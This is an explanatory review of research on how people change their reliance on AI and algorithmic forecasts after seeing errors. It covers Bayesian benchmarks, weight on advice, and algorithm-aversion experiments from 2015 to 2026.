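# How people change their reliance on an AI estimate after learning that it was wrong

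## How much one wrong estimate should change a person's reliance

Software now regularly gives people estimates, such as arrival times, price forecasts, likely diagnoses and answers to questions. People often learn later what really happened and can see how far off the estimate was. Psychologists, economists and researchers in human-computer interaction study whether people then keep using the software, use it less, or stop using it. Judging whether any of these reactions is too strong or too weak requires a standard for how much a single error should count. Probability theory provides one, but applying it requires a few inputs that differ from person to person.

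A navigation app predicts that a driver's journey will take 40 minutes, but it takes 60. The driver now has *outcome feedback*, which is information about what happened that a person receives after seeing or using an estimate. The *gap* between the estimate and the outcome is 20 minutes. What should the driver expect tomorrow, when the app shows 40 minutes again?

If a navigation app underestimates a drive by 20 minutes, how much the driver should change their reliance on it depends on the cause of the error. The app may be biased and underestimate this route every day, in which case tomorrow's estimate will also be too low. Or a lorry may have broken down on the ring road. Such a breakdown is *noise*, meaning variation in outcomes that no forecaster could have predicted from the available information. If the driver added 20 minutes to every future estimate because of one breakdown, they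 would arrive early on most days.

*Travel Time Prediction from Sparse Open Data* (2026) compares a simple calculation of journey times and a better model against Google's travel times. The simple calculation's estimates were 21% too short on average. The better model's were 1% too long on average, because its errors in both directions roughly cancelled out. Anyone using the simple calculation should add about a quarter to every estimate, but a user of the better model should leave its estimates alone, even after one of them turns out to be wrong.

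*Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Emergency Medical Dispatch* (Abid, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of noise from two years of ambulance trips in southern Sweden. Trips on the same route at the same hour of day still varied a lot. Across all routes, half the trips took 31 minutes or less, but one in twenty took more than 70. A single predicted figure doesn't show that spread. Some of the longest trips may also be recording errors, where the crew registered its departure or arrival at the wrong moment, so a gap between the estimate and the recorded time can come from a mistake in the record.

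### Trust, reliance and compliance

*Trust* is the attitude a person reports towards the AI. *Reliance* is behaviour, and means how far the person's decisions depend on the AI's output over time. A driver who gets angry at the app but opens it again the next morning has lost some trust and none of their reliance. *Compliance* is narrower than reliance and means acting on one particular recommendation, or adopting one particular estimate. Definitions vary a little. In *Missing Pieces*, a study of gig drivers, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) describe reliance as letting the AI recommend decisions and compliance as following the ones it recommends.

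Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, argued that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex to understand completely. The link between the two appears fairly loose. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's scores on a trust questionnaire and their tendency to follow the AI's recommendation, so about 82% of the variation in that tendency is due to other causes. One of these is availability. A student in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) called AI "terrible at math", and the same interviews include the remark "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and argued that trust scores do not show whether people rely on an AI when they should. A fall in reported trust after an error is therefore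 evidence of a change in attitude, and researchers still need to measure whether behaviour changed.

For numerical estimates the usual behavioural measure is *weight on advice*, the share of the distance from a person's first answer to the advice that their final answer covers:

(final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Someone who first guesses 60, sees advice of 80 and settles on 70 gives the advice a weight of (70 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it. The weight from a single round measures compliance, and the average over many rounds measures reliance. When the advice is close to the first guess, the denominator is so small that slight changes in the final answer change the weight a lot. The weight is undefined when the two match exactly.

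In *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) take 0.5 as the rational weight to give advice when the two estimates are independent, which is right if both are equally accurate. If one is more accurate and neither is biased, the best weight on the advice is the person's error variance divided by the sum of the two error variances. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation, a measure of typical spread.) For example, if a person's errors have a standard deviation of 20 and the AI's errors have a standard deviation of 10, the person should give the AI's estimate a weight of 400/(400 + 100) = 0.8.

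People mostly give advice less weight than they should. Across 129 datasets with 17,296 participants, Bailey and colleagues found average weights of 32%, 37% and 48% for advisers whose descriptions suggested low, neutral and high quality. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* contrasts this with other kinds of belief revision, in which people err in both directions rather than consistently leaning towards their own view. In studies of AI errors, a low weight after an error may therefore be the same low weight the person gave before it. Only a comparison with earlier rounds, or with people who saw no error, can show whether the error reduced it.

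In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) asked people to estimate the number of people in photographs. Participants gave less weight to advice that was twice the true number than to correct advice. The drop was more than 14% when the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm and 11% when it was labeled as coming from a crowd. People still relied more on the algorithm overall, so they can generally prefer a source even when they penalize its bad advice more.

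### When the estimate is simply right or wrong

Suppose the driver only cares whether the app gets them to work on time. Each trip then counts as a success or a failure, and Bayes' rule, the rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence, reduces to simple counting. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, use this version as their benchmark for AI users:

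new belief = (S·p + successes) / (S + successes + failures)

In the Beta-Bernoulli model, p is the probability of a correct estimate that the person believed in at the start, and S, the *prior strength*, is the number of past observations that this initial belief is equivalent to. A driver with p = 0.8 and S = 10 has the same belief as someone who started with no opinion and then saw ten trips, eight of them with a correct estimate. One wrong estimate lowers the driver's probability to 8/11, or 0.727. With S = 2, the same error lowers it to 1.6/3, or 0.533.

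| Prior strength S | Belief before | After one failure | After one success instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.800 | 0.533 | 0.867 |
| 10 | 0.800 | 0.727 | 0.818 |
| 50 | 0.800 | 0.784 | 0.804 |

So two people can start from the same belief, see the same error and end up 19 points apart, with both having revised their beliefs correctly. An experimenter who doesn't know S can't tell whether either of them over-reacted. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) therefore asked participants about S indirectly, and found that they revised their beliefs at roughly half the Bayesian rate.

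At every prior strength in the table, a failure moves the belief four times as far as a success does. This difference comes from expecting success, though it is easy to mistake for prejudice. Someone who believes the AI is 80% accurate expects four successes for every failure, so a failure surprises them more. For the same reason, it takes four successes to bring the belief back to 0.8 after one failure, whatever the value of S. Higher expectations make the recovery longer. DeepMind (2020), Google's AI laboratory, described Google Maps' arrival times as accurate for over 97% of trips. A driver who took 97% as their p would need about 32 good trips to make up for one bad one.

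The model makes some strong assumptions. It treats the AI's accuracy as fixed and all failures as equal. But an error that the AI made with high stated confidence is worse news than an error on what it presented as a coin-toss, since it also counts against the confidence figures. People seem to notice this. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants who worked with an overconfident AI changed their baseline trust faster after errors than after correct answers, with estimated learning rates of 0.46 and 0.29. (A learning rate is the fraction of a surprise that goes into the new belief.)

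### When the miss has a size

Counting failures throws away the 20 minutes. To use them, the driver needs a view about how large the app's bias could be and how noisy journeys are. Say the driver starts out thinking that the bias on this route is probably near zero, with a standard deviation of 5 minutes, and that noise has a standard deviation of 15 minutes. If both follow a bell curve, the share of the miss that the driver should put down to bias is

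5² / (5² + 15²) = 25/250 = 0.1

and the expected bias after a 20-minute miss is 2 minutes. The sensible forecast for tomorrow is 42 minutes, not 60. The driver has also learned very little about the bias overall: its standard deviation falls only from 5 minutes to about 4.7.

Evidence of bias builds quickly when errors repeat, because noise averages out over trips and bias doesn't. If nine trips in a row ran 20 minutes over the estimate on average, the expected bias would be 10 minutes.

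Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, give the general form of this calculation, which adds a term for how fast the underlying quantity changes. If roadworks may have started this week, or the company has just updated the app, old experience is less relevant and the new miss should count for more. Suppose such changes add uncertainty about the bias with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. The share rises to (25 + 100)/(25 + 100 + 225), about 0.36, so the same 20-minute miss now implies a bias of about 7 minutes.

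A learner should update less when a miss comes from noise and more when it comes from a real change, but both first appear as a surprise, and Piray and Daw stress how easily a learner (or a scientist studying one) can confuse them. The difference shows up over time, because misses tend to continue in the same direction after a real change, while under pure noise one day's miss doesn't help predict the next day's.

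So far the driver has known how noisy the forecasts are, but in practice a large miss is also evidence about the noise. A driver might think the noise is equally likely to have a standard deviation of 5 minutes or 15. A 20-minute miss would be very unlikely if the standard deviation were 5 and fairly ordinary if it were 15, so it shifts the odds to about 11 to 1 in favour of 15. The expected bias is then only 2.7 minutes. A 10-minute miss would have implied a slightly larger expected bias, of 3 minutes, because a precise app that runs short could still plausibly produce it.

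So the driver mostly learns from the bigger miss that the errors in these forecasts vary widely. That can be a good reason to leave earlier for a flight, even if the driver's best single guess hardly changes. Whether it is also a reason to use the app less depends on the source of the variation. Variation caused by the road will affect every other forecaster too. If the app is the source, another forecaster might do better, and the driver can only find out by comparing the two on the same trips.

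### The person's own error rate

How much to rely on the AI depends on how accurate the person would be without it, as well as on these numbers. If the driver would have guessed 35 minutes without the app, the lorry would have made that guess wrong by 25 minutes. A person should still rely on an AI that makes errors if their own estimates would be less accurate.

In the right-or-wrong case, suppose a person who gets 65% of cases right alone has to choose between their own answer and the AI's. With S = 10, one failure lowers their belief in the AI from 0.8 to 0.727. They should still use the AI's answer, because 0.727 is higher than 0.65. With S = 2, the belief drops to 0.533, so they should use their own answer instead. The change is more gradual when people can blend the two estimates. In the earlier example, the error standard deviations were 20 for the person and 10 for the AI. If a bad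 miss raises the AI's figure to 15, the best weight on its advice falls from 0.8 to 0.64, which is still well over half.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person goes with the AI when the two disagree. It leaves out cases where they agree because those don't show whom the person followed. The right level of reliance is the one a rational decision-maker would choose with the information available at the time.

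This departs from a common definition of appropriate reliance, which is accepting the AI's correct recommendations and rejecting its wrong ones. Guo and colleagues point out that in some experiments, people with AI help did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they relied on it too little. Yet under the common definition, most of the loss came from accepting wrong recommendations, and so from relying on it too much. Guo and colleagues' criticism of the definition seems right. If an AI is right 80% of the time and nobody can tell its good answers from its bad ones, the best policy may well be to accept all of them. A fifth of the accepted answers would be wrong, but accepting them would still have been reasonable.

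One framework divides the loss from poor decisions into two parts. *Reliance loss* comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and *discrimination loss* comes from following it on the wrong occasions. A driver who uses a traffic app on the right number of days, but on quiet Sundays instead of weekday mornings, has only discrimination loss. The framework measures both losses in payoffs, so it also takes into account how much a change in reliance matters. If the person and the AI are about equally good, almost any level of reliance does equally well, and a large change in behaviour after an error reduces the payoff very little.

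People can also hold accurate beliefs and still not act on them. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, had 89 people judge the direction of moving dots with help from seven artificial advisers, and compared every decision with a Bayesian optimum. Participants gave too much weight to their own judgement, even in an experiment that gave them explicit descriptions of the adviser's accuracy and their own. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants who received extra information estimated the AI's accuracy on one type of recommendation at 70.9%, closer to the true 73.3% than the other participants' estimate of 65.1%, but the two groups used its recommendations in much the same way. Correcting people's beliefs about an AI may therefore improve their decisions less than hoped.

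### Over-correcting, not reacting and blaming luck

*Over-correction* means lowering belief or reliance by more than the evidence in the gap warrants. Given the figures above, the driver who adds 20 minutes to every future estimate over-corrects, and so does one who deletes the app and goes back to worse guesses. Deleting the app is also an example of *algorithm aversion*, a narrower term from experiments in 2015 that means preferring a human forecaster to an algorithm that forecasts better, especially after seeing the algorithm err.

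A strong reaction can still be reasonable. New users have little past experience to weigh against the miss, and after an update, even a long-time user's experience may no longer apply. A strong reaction also makes sense when the error reveals a lasting problem. For example, an app that sends a car towards a bridge that closed last year will do it again tomorrow. If being late would have serious consequences, a driver may reasonably allow much more time after a miss, even if they think only slightly worse of the app.

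Not changing one's belief at all is harder to defend, since the formula gives some change after any failure. With long experience, the change is tiny. At S = 500, one failure lowers the estimate from 0.8 to 0.798, a difference too small for people to report on a scale from 0 to 100. Unchanged behaviour is easier to justify than unchanged belief, because it is correct whenever the AI remains the better option. Not reacting becomes a problem when someone with a weak prior sees repeated failures. *Conservative updating* is a change in the right direction that is smaller than Bayes' rule requires.

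A driver who blames traffic for the 20-minute miss is mostly right. On the figures used here, the driver should attribute 18 of those minutes to noise and only 2 to the app. Blaming luck is reasonable when outcomes vary a lot and the misses fall on both sides of the estimate. It becomes an excuse when the misses keep falling on the same side, and by the ninth such trip, half of the average miss is due to the app. Someone who blames traffic for the app's late arrivals should also accept that some of its punctual ones were due to empty roads.

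## Watching a statistical model err: the 2015 admissions and airline experiments

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five experiments in which some participants watched a statistical model make forecasts before deciding whether to bet money on it. Those who had seen the model's errors were less willing to bet on it, even though it forecast better than they did. The researchers concluded that people forgive human errors more readily than algorithmic ones. Many participants almost certainly picked the worse forecaster, but it is much less clear that they drew the wrong lesson from the errors, because on several measures people who had never seen the model's forecasts expected far too much of it.

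### The five studies

Study 1 took place in a laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, with 361 participants. Each played an admissions officer and forecast how well real MBA students had done, as a percentile among their classmates. The measure of success combined grades, the respect of fellow students, the prestige of the first employer and job success two years after graduation. Participants and the model had the same details from each application, such as test scores, interview quality and work experience.

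Dietvorst and colleagues randomly assigned people to four groups. One group forecast the results of 15 applicants and saw the true percentile after each forecast. A second group only saw the model's forecast and the true percentile for 15 applicants. A third group made their own forecasts and also saw the model's. The control group skipped this practice stage.

Everyone was then given ten more applicants and could earn a dollar for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth. Before starting, participants had to choose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for all ten.

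The other studies varied this design. In Study 2, all 206 participants saw both forecasters, but different participants were paid under different rules. Studies 3a and 3b recruited people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid jobs, and gave them a new task, which was to guess where a US state ranked, from 1 to 50, by its number of departing airline passengers. They used facts such as the state's population rank and its number of major airports. They made ten practice forecasts and one paid forecast, which earned a dollar if it was exactly right and 15 cents less for each rank of error. Study 4 returned to the admissions task, but participants chose between the model and a participant from Study 1.

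| Study | Participants | Practice forecasts | Model's average error | Human's average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (admissions) | 361 | 15 | 23.1 percentiles | 26.7 percentiles |
| 2 (admissions, both seen) | 206 | 15 | 22.6 percentiles | 29.1 percentiles |
| 3a (airlines) | 410 | 10 | 4.3 ranks | 8.5 ranks |
| 3b (airlines) | 1,036 | 10 | 4.4 ranks | 8.3 ranks |
| 4 (admissions, another person) | 354 | 15 | 23.1 percentiles | 26.7 percentiles |

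The table shows errors from the practice stage for participants who saw both forecasters. These participants had the best evidence in favour of the model. Across the five studies, 610 of the 741 saw it make a smaller average error than the human, but as a group they were among the least likely to choose it.

The published test statistics imply that people who saw both forecasters chose the model less often than people who had never seen its results, by at most 41 percentage points in Study 1, 24 in Study 4, 16 in Study 3b and 13 in Study 3a. The effect was smallest in the airline task, where the model's lead was largest. The airline studies also used different participants, so the model's larger lead may not explain the smaller effect, but the pattern is what we would expect if people paid some attention to relative accuracy.

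Study 3a gave the weakest evidence. The difference in choices was significant (p = 0.030), but not after Dietvorst and colleagues excluded the seven people who had not seen the model outperform the human forecasts (p = 0.111). They also disclosed that some similar earlier studies had produced weaker results, which is why they repeated Study 3a as Study 3b with two and a half times as many people. Study 3b gave a clear result with or without this exclusion, so the effect in the airline task looks real, though much smaller than in Study 1.

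In Study 1, participants would have earned an average bonus of $1.78 by betting on the model's forecasts and $1.38 by betting on their own, so choosing their own cost them about a fifth of the bonus. In Study 3b, it cost them about two fifths.

### Forgiving the human

Participants also rated their confidence in each forecaster from 1 (none) to 5 (a lot). The table compares the control group with people who saw only the forecaster being rated.

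| Study | Confidence in the model: control group | After seeing the model | Confidence in the human: control group | After seeing the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.04 | 2.49 | 2.70 | 2.47 |
| 3a | 3.40 | 3.34 | 2.85 | 2.90 |
| 3b | 3.75 | 3.34 | 2.92 | 2.78 |
| 4 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 3.11 | 2.79 |

Dietvorst and colleagues pooled the participants who had seen the model perform and found that they had significantly less confidence in it than those who hadn't, in all four studies. Seeing the human perform significantly lowered confidence in the human only in Study 4, even though the human's errors were larger. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, call this "asymmetrical forgiveness" and list it as one of five mechanisms behind algorithm aversion, though feeling betrayed may sometimes make people harsher on a human adviser.

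In Studies 1, 3a and 3b, however, the human was the participant. How readily people excuse their own bad forecasts may have nothing to do with how they treat other people's. Study 4 was the only one of the five in which the human was somebody else, and it was also the one in which seeing the human err reduced confidence in the human, by 0.32 points, compared with 0.44 for the model. Some asymmetry remained in people's choices, since seeing the other person's errors did not significantly reduce the share who bet on that person. But the evidence that people forgive *others* more readily than algorithms comes from one study of 354 people, and the difference between the two drops in confidence was slight.

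In every study, participants rated their confidence after they had chosen a forecaster. Dietvorst and colleagues used a statistical analysis to argue that lower confidence in the model led people to abandon it. But the choice could also have lowered their confidence ratings for the model, since someone who has just bet on their own forecasts has a reason to play it down.

Confidence explains only part of the choices. In Study 1, people who had seen both forecasters were about equally confident in the two (2.63 for the model and 2.66 for themselves). Across the studies, most people with equal confidence in both bet on the human, especially if they had seen the model perform. They seem to have needed more than equal confidence in the model to give up their own judgement.

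Study 2 shows how much the choice depends on people's confidence in their own forecasts. People chose the model less often under the easiest payment rule to satisfy, which rewarded any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth. They were about as confident in the model as people under the other rules, but more confident in their own forecasts (3.20 against 2.67).

Participants thought that humans were better than the model at learning from mistakes and at improving with practice. If so, a person's early errors would be a poor guide to their later ones, which could justify some leniency. But people barely improved in these tasks, at least over so few rounds. In Study 2, the average human error was 29.1 percentiles in practice and 28.6 in the paid forecasts.

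### Over-correction, or a correction?

None of the studies measured how accurate participants expected the model to be before they saw it. A fall in confidence could therefore mean that people over-corrected, or that they had expected too much and came closer to the truth. The control group offers a partial check because, with random assignment, its answers show roughly what the other participants would have believed without the practice stage.

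In Study 1, the control group thought that the model's forecasts would be within 5 percentiles of the truth 47% of the time. The model's average earnings imply that the true figure was about 18%. People who had watched only the model estimated 28%, and those who had watched both forecasters estimated 37%. Seeing the errors brought people's estimates closer to the truth, but on this measure they still adjusted too little.

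The group that saw only the model made a different mistake, which was to overrate their own forecasts. They estimated that their forecasts would be close enough 33% of the time and the model's 28% of the time, but the true figure for participants was about 14%. They had good reason to think less of the model, but they had received no feedback on their own forecasts. Given what they believed, it was sensible to bet on themselves.

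Study 3b similarly asked participants how many of the 50 states the model would get exactly right, and how many they would get themselves. The control group expected 30.4 for the model and 16.7 for themselves, but the true numbers were 6.0 and 2.2. People who had seen only the model's errors expected it to get 15.2, and people who had seen only their own expected to get 8.4. Both figures are about half the control group's, so participants lowered their expectations of the model and of themselves by about the same proportion.

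Under the Beta-Bernoulli rule, the two reductions are roughly consistent with people learning about both forecasters in the same way. Given ten practice forecasts at the true hit rates, the rule produces the fall for the model if people's initial belief was worth about 6 observations, and the fall for the human if it was worth about 7.5. These figures are close, though they are rough because they come from group averages. A person who learned about both forecasters in the same way would still have lowered their estimate for the model by more states, because they had expected more of it. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) also mentions inflated initial expectations as a possible reason people rely less on algorithms after errors.

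Study 3b, however, provides the best sign in the five studies that people over-corrected their beliefs. Participants also estimated how many ranks the model's forecasts were off by on average. The control group's estimate was 5.1, already a little worse than the true 4.3. People who had seen both forecasters estimated 6.5, so the evidence had moved them away from the truth. They judged their own average error correctly, at 8.3 ranks. This over-correction didn't appear in Study 3a, where people who had seen the model gave slightly lower estimates of its error than the control group did, although the difference was not significant.

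Even the people who overestimated the model's errors thought, on average, that it was nearly two ranks more accurate than they were. Among participants in Study 3b who thought the model was more likely than they were to make perfect forecasts, 63% of those who had not seen its results bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had. A large minority therefore bet against the model even though they expected it to do better on this measure, and seeing its errors made this more common.

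Every group that Dietvorst and colleagues asked about both forecasters thought the model was more likely to make a perfect prediction. This counts against the popular explanation, suggested in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), that people may avoid algorithms because they want perfect predictions and have little tolerance for mistakes. Wanting perfection should have made the model more attractive to them, unless the size of the errors matters in some other way, as Dietvorst and Bharti argue from experiments described in Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*

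### Letting people adjust the forecast

The 2015 design made people rely on the model entirely or not at all, so a small drop in someone's belief in the model could end their reliance on it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested what happens when people can use the model and change its forecasts a little.

In the first experiment, 288 people in the laboratory forecast the percentiles of 20 high-school students on a maths test, for a bonus of up to $5. All read that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Among those who had to choose between their own forecasts and the model's unchanged forecasts, 32% chose the model's. The share was 76% among people who could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% among those who could overrule 10 of the 20 completely. People who could change the model's forecasts also made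 smaller errors and earned more, because more of them used the model.

The second experiment, with 816 people online, varied the size of the permitted adjustment. When no adjustment was allowed, 47% chose the model. When people could adjust its forecasts by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, 71%, 71% and 68% chose it. Two percentiles is trivial compared with the model's average error of 17.5, and people with this limit moved the forecasts by only 1.3 on average. They apparently wanted some say in the forecast and didn't much care how much. The result also holds in the airline task. An earlier draft of Dietvorst and colleagues' *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* includes a version with 1,040 people, in which 47% chose the model when they couldn't change it and 75% or 77% chose it when they could.

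Participants in these experiments knew the model's average error but saw none of its individual errors before they chose. The third experiment, with 818 people, added outcome feedback. In a first round of ten forecasts, half the participants had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, a quarter could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, and a quarter could use them however they liked. They then learned their average error and earnings, and chose whether to use the model alone, their own forecasts alone, or the model with adjustments in a second round.

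In the 2016 experiment, only 11% to 19% of each group went back to using their own forecasts alone, and the rest kept using the model in some form. In the 2015 experiments, most people who had seen the model err preferred their own forecasts. Much of the difference is probably due to the options people were given, since the most popular choice in 2016 wasn't available in 2015. The feedback also differed, because people in the 2016 experiment received a single average, while those in 2015 saw the errors one at a time.

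Limited adjustments did little harm. In the second round, people who chose to adjust the model's estimates by up to 10 percentiles had an average error of 17.9, about the same as those who used the estimates unchanged (18.2). Those who adjusted freely had an average error of 20.3, and those who used only their own estimates 24.5. Participants chose their own method, so careless forecasters may have been more likely to choose the less accurate ones.

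Experience with adjusting the model's forecasts also seemed to make people more willing to use them unchanged. In the second round, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the forecasts chose the unchanged model, compared with 12% of those who had been forced to use it unchanged. Dietvorst and colleagues point out that this comparison may be flawed, because the people who had to use the model made no forecasts of their own in the first round and so never found out how badly they would have done.

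It is uncertain whether being able to adjust a model's forecasts makes people more forgiving of its errors. The earlier draft said that it did, because the satisfaction and confidence of people who could adjust the forecasts fell less after they learned about the errors. The published version leaves this result out of the main text. Before the second rating, participants had also learned about two other forecasting methods, so either the feedback or the comparison with those methods could have changed their answers.

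A further experiment, with 2,014 responses, bears on whether people are harder on algorithms than on other people. Participants could use forecasts from either an algorithm or another person, and were told in both cases that the forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they could not change the forecasts, 46% chose the algorithm's over their own, but only 21% chose the other person's. Letting them adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised these shares to 69% and 41%. People were reluctant to rely on either source, but more reluctant to rely on a human than on an algorithm with the same known average error.

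### Does the effect appear in later experiments?

Some later work agrees with the 2015 result. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites Renier and colleagues (2021) as finding that people lose trust in algorithms faster after errors, regardless of severity. Prahl and Van Swol (2017) had people forecast numbers of orthopaedic surgeries with advice from an algorithm or a human expert. *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it* (Tse, Hanaki and Mao, 2024) summarises the results: people used the two kinds of advice about equally on average, but their use of the algorithm's advice fell significantly more after severe errors. This study tests asymmetrical forgiveness more closely than most of the 2015 studies did, because the human was an adviser rather than the participant.

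Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023) did not reproduce the effect in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*. Their participants managed flood protection for a city and had to forecast the level of a river. In each of ten rounds, they made a forecast, saw advice, revised their forecast and then learned the actual level. They lost money for every centimetre of error. Everyone received the same advice, but 42 people thought it came from an algorithm and 45 thought it came from a human expert. The advice was very bad in the first round, when anyone who followed it lost 30% of their starting money, and good in the other nine.

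If people forgive humans more readily than algorithms, the weight on advice should have fallen more in the algorithm group between rounds 1 and 2. The estimated difference between the groups was only 0.007. But with so few people, the margin of error runs from about −0.26 to +0.28, which is wide compared with the average weight on advice of 0.36. The study could easily have missed an effect of the kind reported in 2015.

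From round 2 to round 10, the weight on advice rose more in the algorithm group, by 0.28, or by 0.32 after adjusting for people's initial expectations. Only the adjusted figure is significant at the 5% level. Leffrang and colleagues interpret this as growing appreciation of the algorithm. The increase may have little to do with recovery from the error, because no comparison group received good advice in all ten rounds.

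People in the 2015 experiments could learn how good the algorithm was and how good they were themselves at the same time. Tse and colleagues separated the two. They asked 288 students at Osaka University to look at a year of prices for an unnamed stock and forecast its price 30 days later. Half the students worked with a good algorithm and read that its average error was 4.9%. The others had a bad one, with an average error of 18.4%. Some students went straight to the main tasks. Others first made ten practice forecasts, then saw either their own results alone or their own and the algorithm's side by side.

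Each student did two versions of the main task. In one, they had to pick either their own forecast or the algorithm's for each stock, and in the other they could submit any number. The table gives the average weight students put on the algorithm's forecast, with the pick-one version first.

| Before the main tasks, students saw | Good algorithm | Bad algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| No results | 0.62 / 0.52 | 0.48 / 0.47 |
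| Their own results | 0.48 / 0.44 | 0.20 / 0.17 |
| Their own and the algorithm's | 0.55 / 0.48 | 0.28 / 0.17 |

The last two rows for the good algorithm are the closest comparison to the 2015 experiments. Unlike in 2015, seeing the algorithm's errors did not reduce the students' reliance on it. The weight they gave it was slightly, but not significantly, higher in both versions, even though the algorithm did worse in practice (5.9%) than they had been led to expect.

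Knowing the average error in advance may be the reason. The students had read the algorithm's error rate, and in the water-level experiment the adviser's average error over the previous 34 periods appeared next to each forecast. People who start with realistic expectations have less to correct when they see errors. The 2015 participants had no such figure and had to learn from the model's errors that it was much less accurate than they had imagined. None of these experiments varied whether people received a track record, so this explanation is a guess.

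Students who saw only their own practice results did give the good algorithm less weight than students with no practice, significantly so in the pick-one version. Yet their own average error was 8.3%, so they had learned from practice that the algorithm was better. Tse and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, although these students had not seen the algorithm make any errors. They suggest that the students had expected to do even worse than 8%, and relied more on themselves after finding out that they were better than they thought.

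The students relied too much on the bad algorithm. Those who had seen their own results knew that they were more than twice as accurate as the algorithm, but they still gave it a weight of 0.17 when they could submit any number. Their final forecasts were worse than their first ones, so they should have ignored it, though they could hardly have known that from the average errors. If the students' and the algorithm's errors were independent and unbiased, and their average errors (8.1% and 18.4%) are used as estimates of the typical spread, the best weight on the algorithm would have been 0.16. The same calculation for the good algorithm gives 0.74, far more than the 0.44 that students gave it.

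## How the size of the error matters: nine forecasting studies from 2020

Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, argued that people have *diminishing sensitivity* to error, meaning that each extra unit of error matters less to them as the error grows. As Chicago Booth explains it, the difference between an exact forecast and one that is off by 2 seems larger to people than the difference between being off by 10 and by 12. An average error, by contrast, counts every unit equally. Diminishing sensitivity can lead people to favour a forecaster that is sometimes almost exact and sometimes far out over one that is always fairly close.

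### An example with two forecasters

Suppose an algorithm and a human each make two forecasts. The algorithm is off by 20 both times, while the human is exactly right once and off by 44 the other time. Which forecaster is better depends on how much worse a large error is than a small one.

| How bad an error is | Algorithm (20 and 20) | Human (0 and 44) | Better forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to its size | 20 | 22 | Algorithm |
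| In proportion to its square | 400 | 968 | Algorithm |
| In proportion to its square root | 4.47 | 3.32 | Human |

If displeasure grows with the square root of the error, the human's bad forecast could be off by as much as 80 before the algorithm became the better choice. The human's average error would then be 40, twice the algorithm's. The human's advantage comes mostly from the exact forecast. A human who missed by 10 and 34 would also have an average error of 22, but would cause an average displeasure of 4.50, slightly more than the algorithm would.

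Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People’s Preferences for Predictions*, illustrates the idea with a general formula for the penalty that a person attaches to an error of size e:

penalty = e^α

With α = 1, every unit of error counts the same. With α = 2, large errors count for much more, which is how many statistical models treat them. Any α between 0 and 1 gives diminishing sensitivity, and when α is close to 0, the person cares only whether the forecast was exactly right. In the example above, even mildly diminishing sensitivity favors the human, who comes out ahead whenever α is below about 0.88.

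Someone who saw these four forecasts could therefore report both average errors correctly and still choose the human. Feedback can reduce reliance in the same way. A person who expected the algorithm to be exactly right quite often might stop using it after learning that it is always off by 20, without misjudging its accuracy. An experimenter who sees only the choice can't distinguish this person from one who over-corrected.

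### What noise does to the choice

The nine studies had 4,820 participants. In some of them, Dietvorst and Bharti had people choose between their own forecasts and an algorithm's on tasks with different amounts of noise. The Association for Psychological Science's *A Cloudy Future* contrasts outcomes determined by an equation with random outcomes. The algorithm always used the best possible strategy, so its errors came only from the noise.

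The more noise there was, the more people chose their own forecasts over the algorithm's, even though noise makes everyone's forecasts worse. They did so even when they recognised that the algorithm was more accurate on average. According to Chicago Booth, their belief that their own forecasts were more likely to be perfect mattered more to them.

In other studies, people chose between two models with the same average performance. They preferred the one with the better chance of a perfect or near-perfect forecast, even though it was more likely to be far off. They would also pay more to upgrade to a model with a better chance of a perfect forecast than to other models with the same average performance and expected earnings. These comparisons are more convincing because both options were models, so people's opinions of their own ability, or of algorithms in general, could not affect the choice.

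Diminishing sensitivity doesn't fully explain why noise drives people back to their own forecasts. Take a driver whose guesses are worse than the best possible algorithm's because they contain an additional error with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. If all errors follow a bell curve, the chances of a forecast within 2 minutes of the truth are:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Algorithm | Driver |
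|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 31% | 14% |
| 30 minutes | 5.3% | 5.0% |

On a quiet route, the algorithm is more than twice as likely as the driver to be nearly exact. On a very unpredictable route, it is only slightly more likely, so a driver who cares about near-exact forecasts has little reason to prefer it. But the driver is never more likely than the algorithm to be nearly exact, so a driver who prefers their own guesses must also overestimate their chance of being nearly right, or want something other than accuracy.

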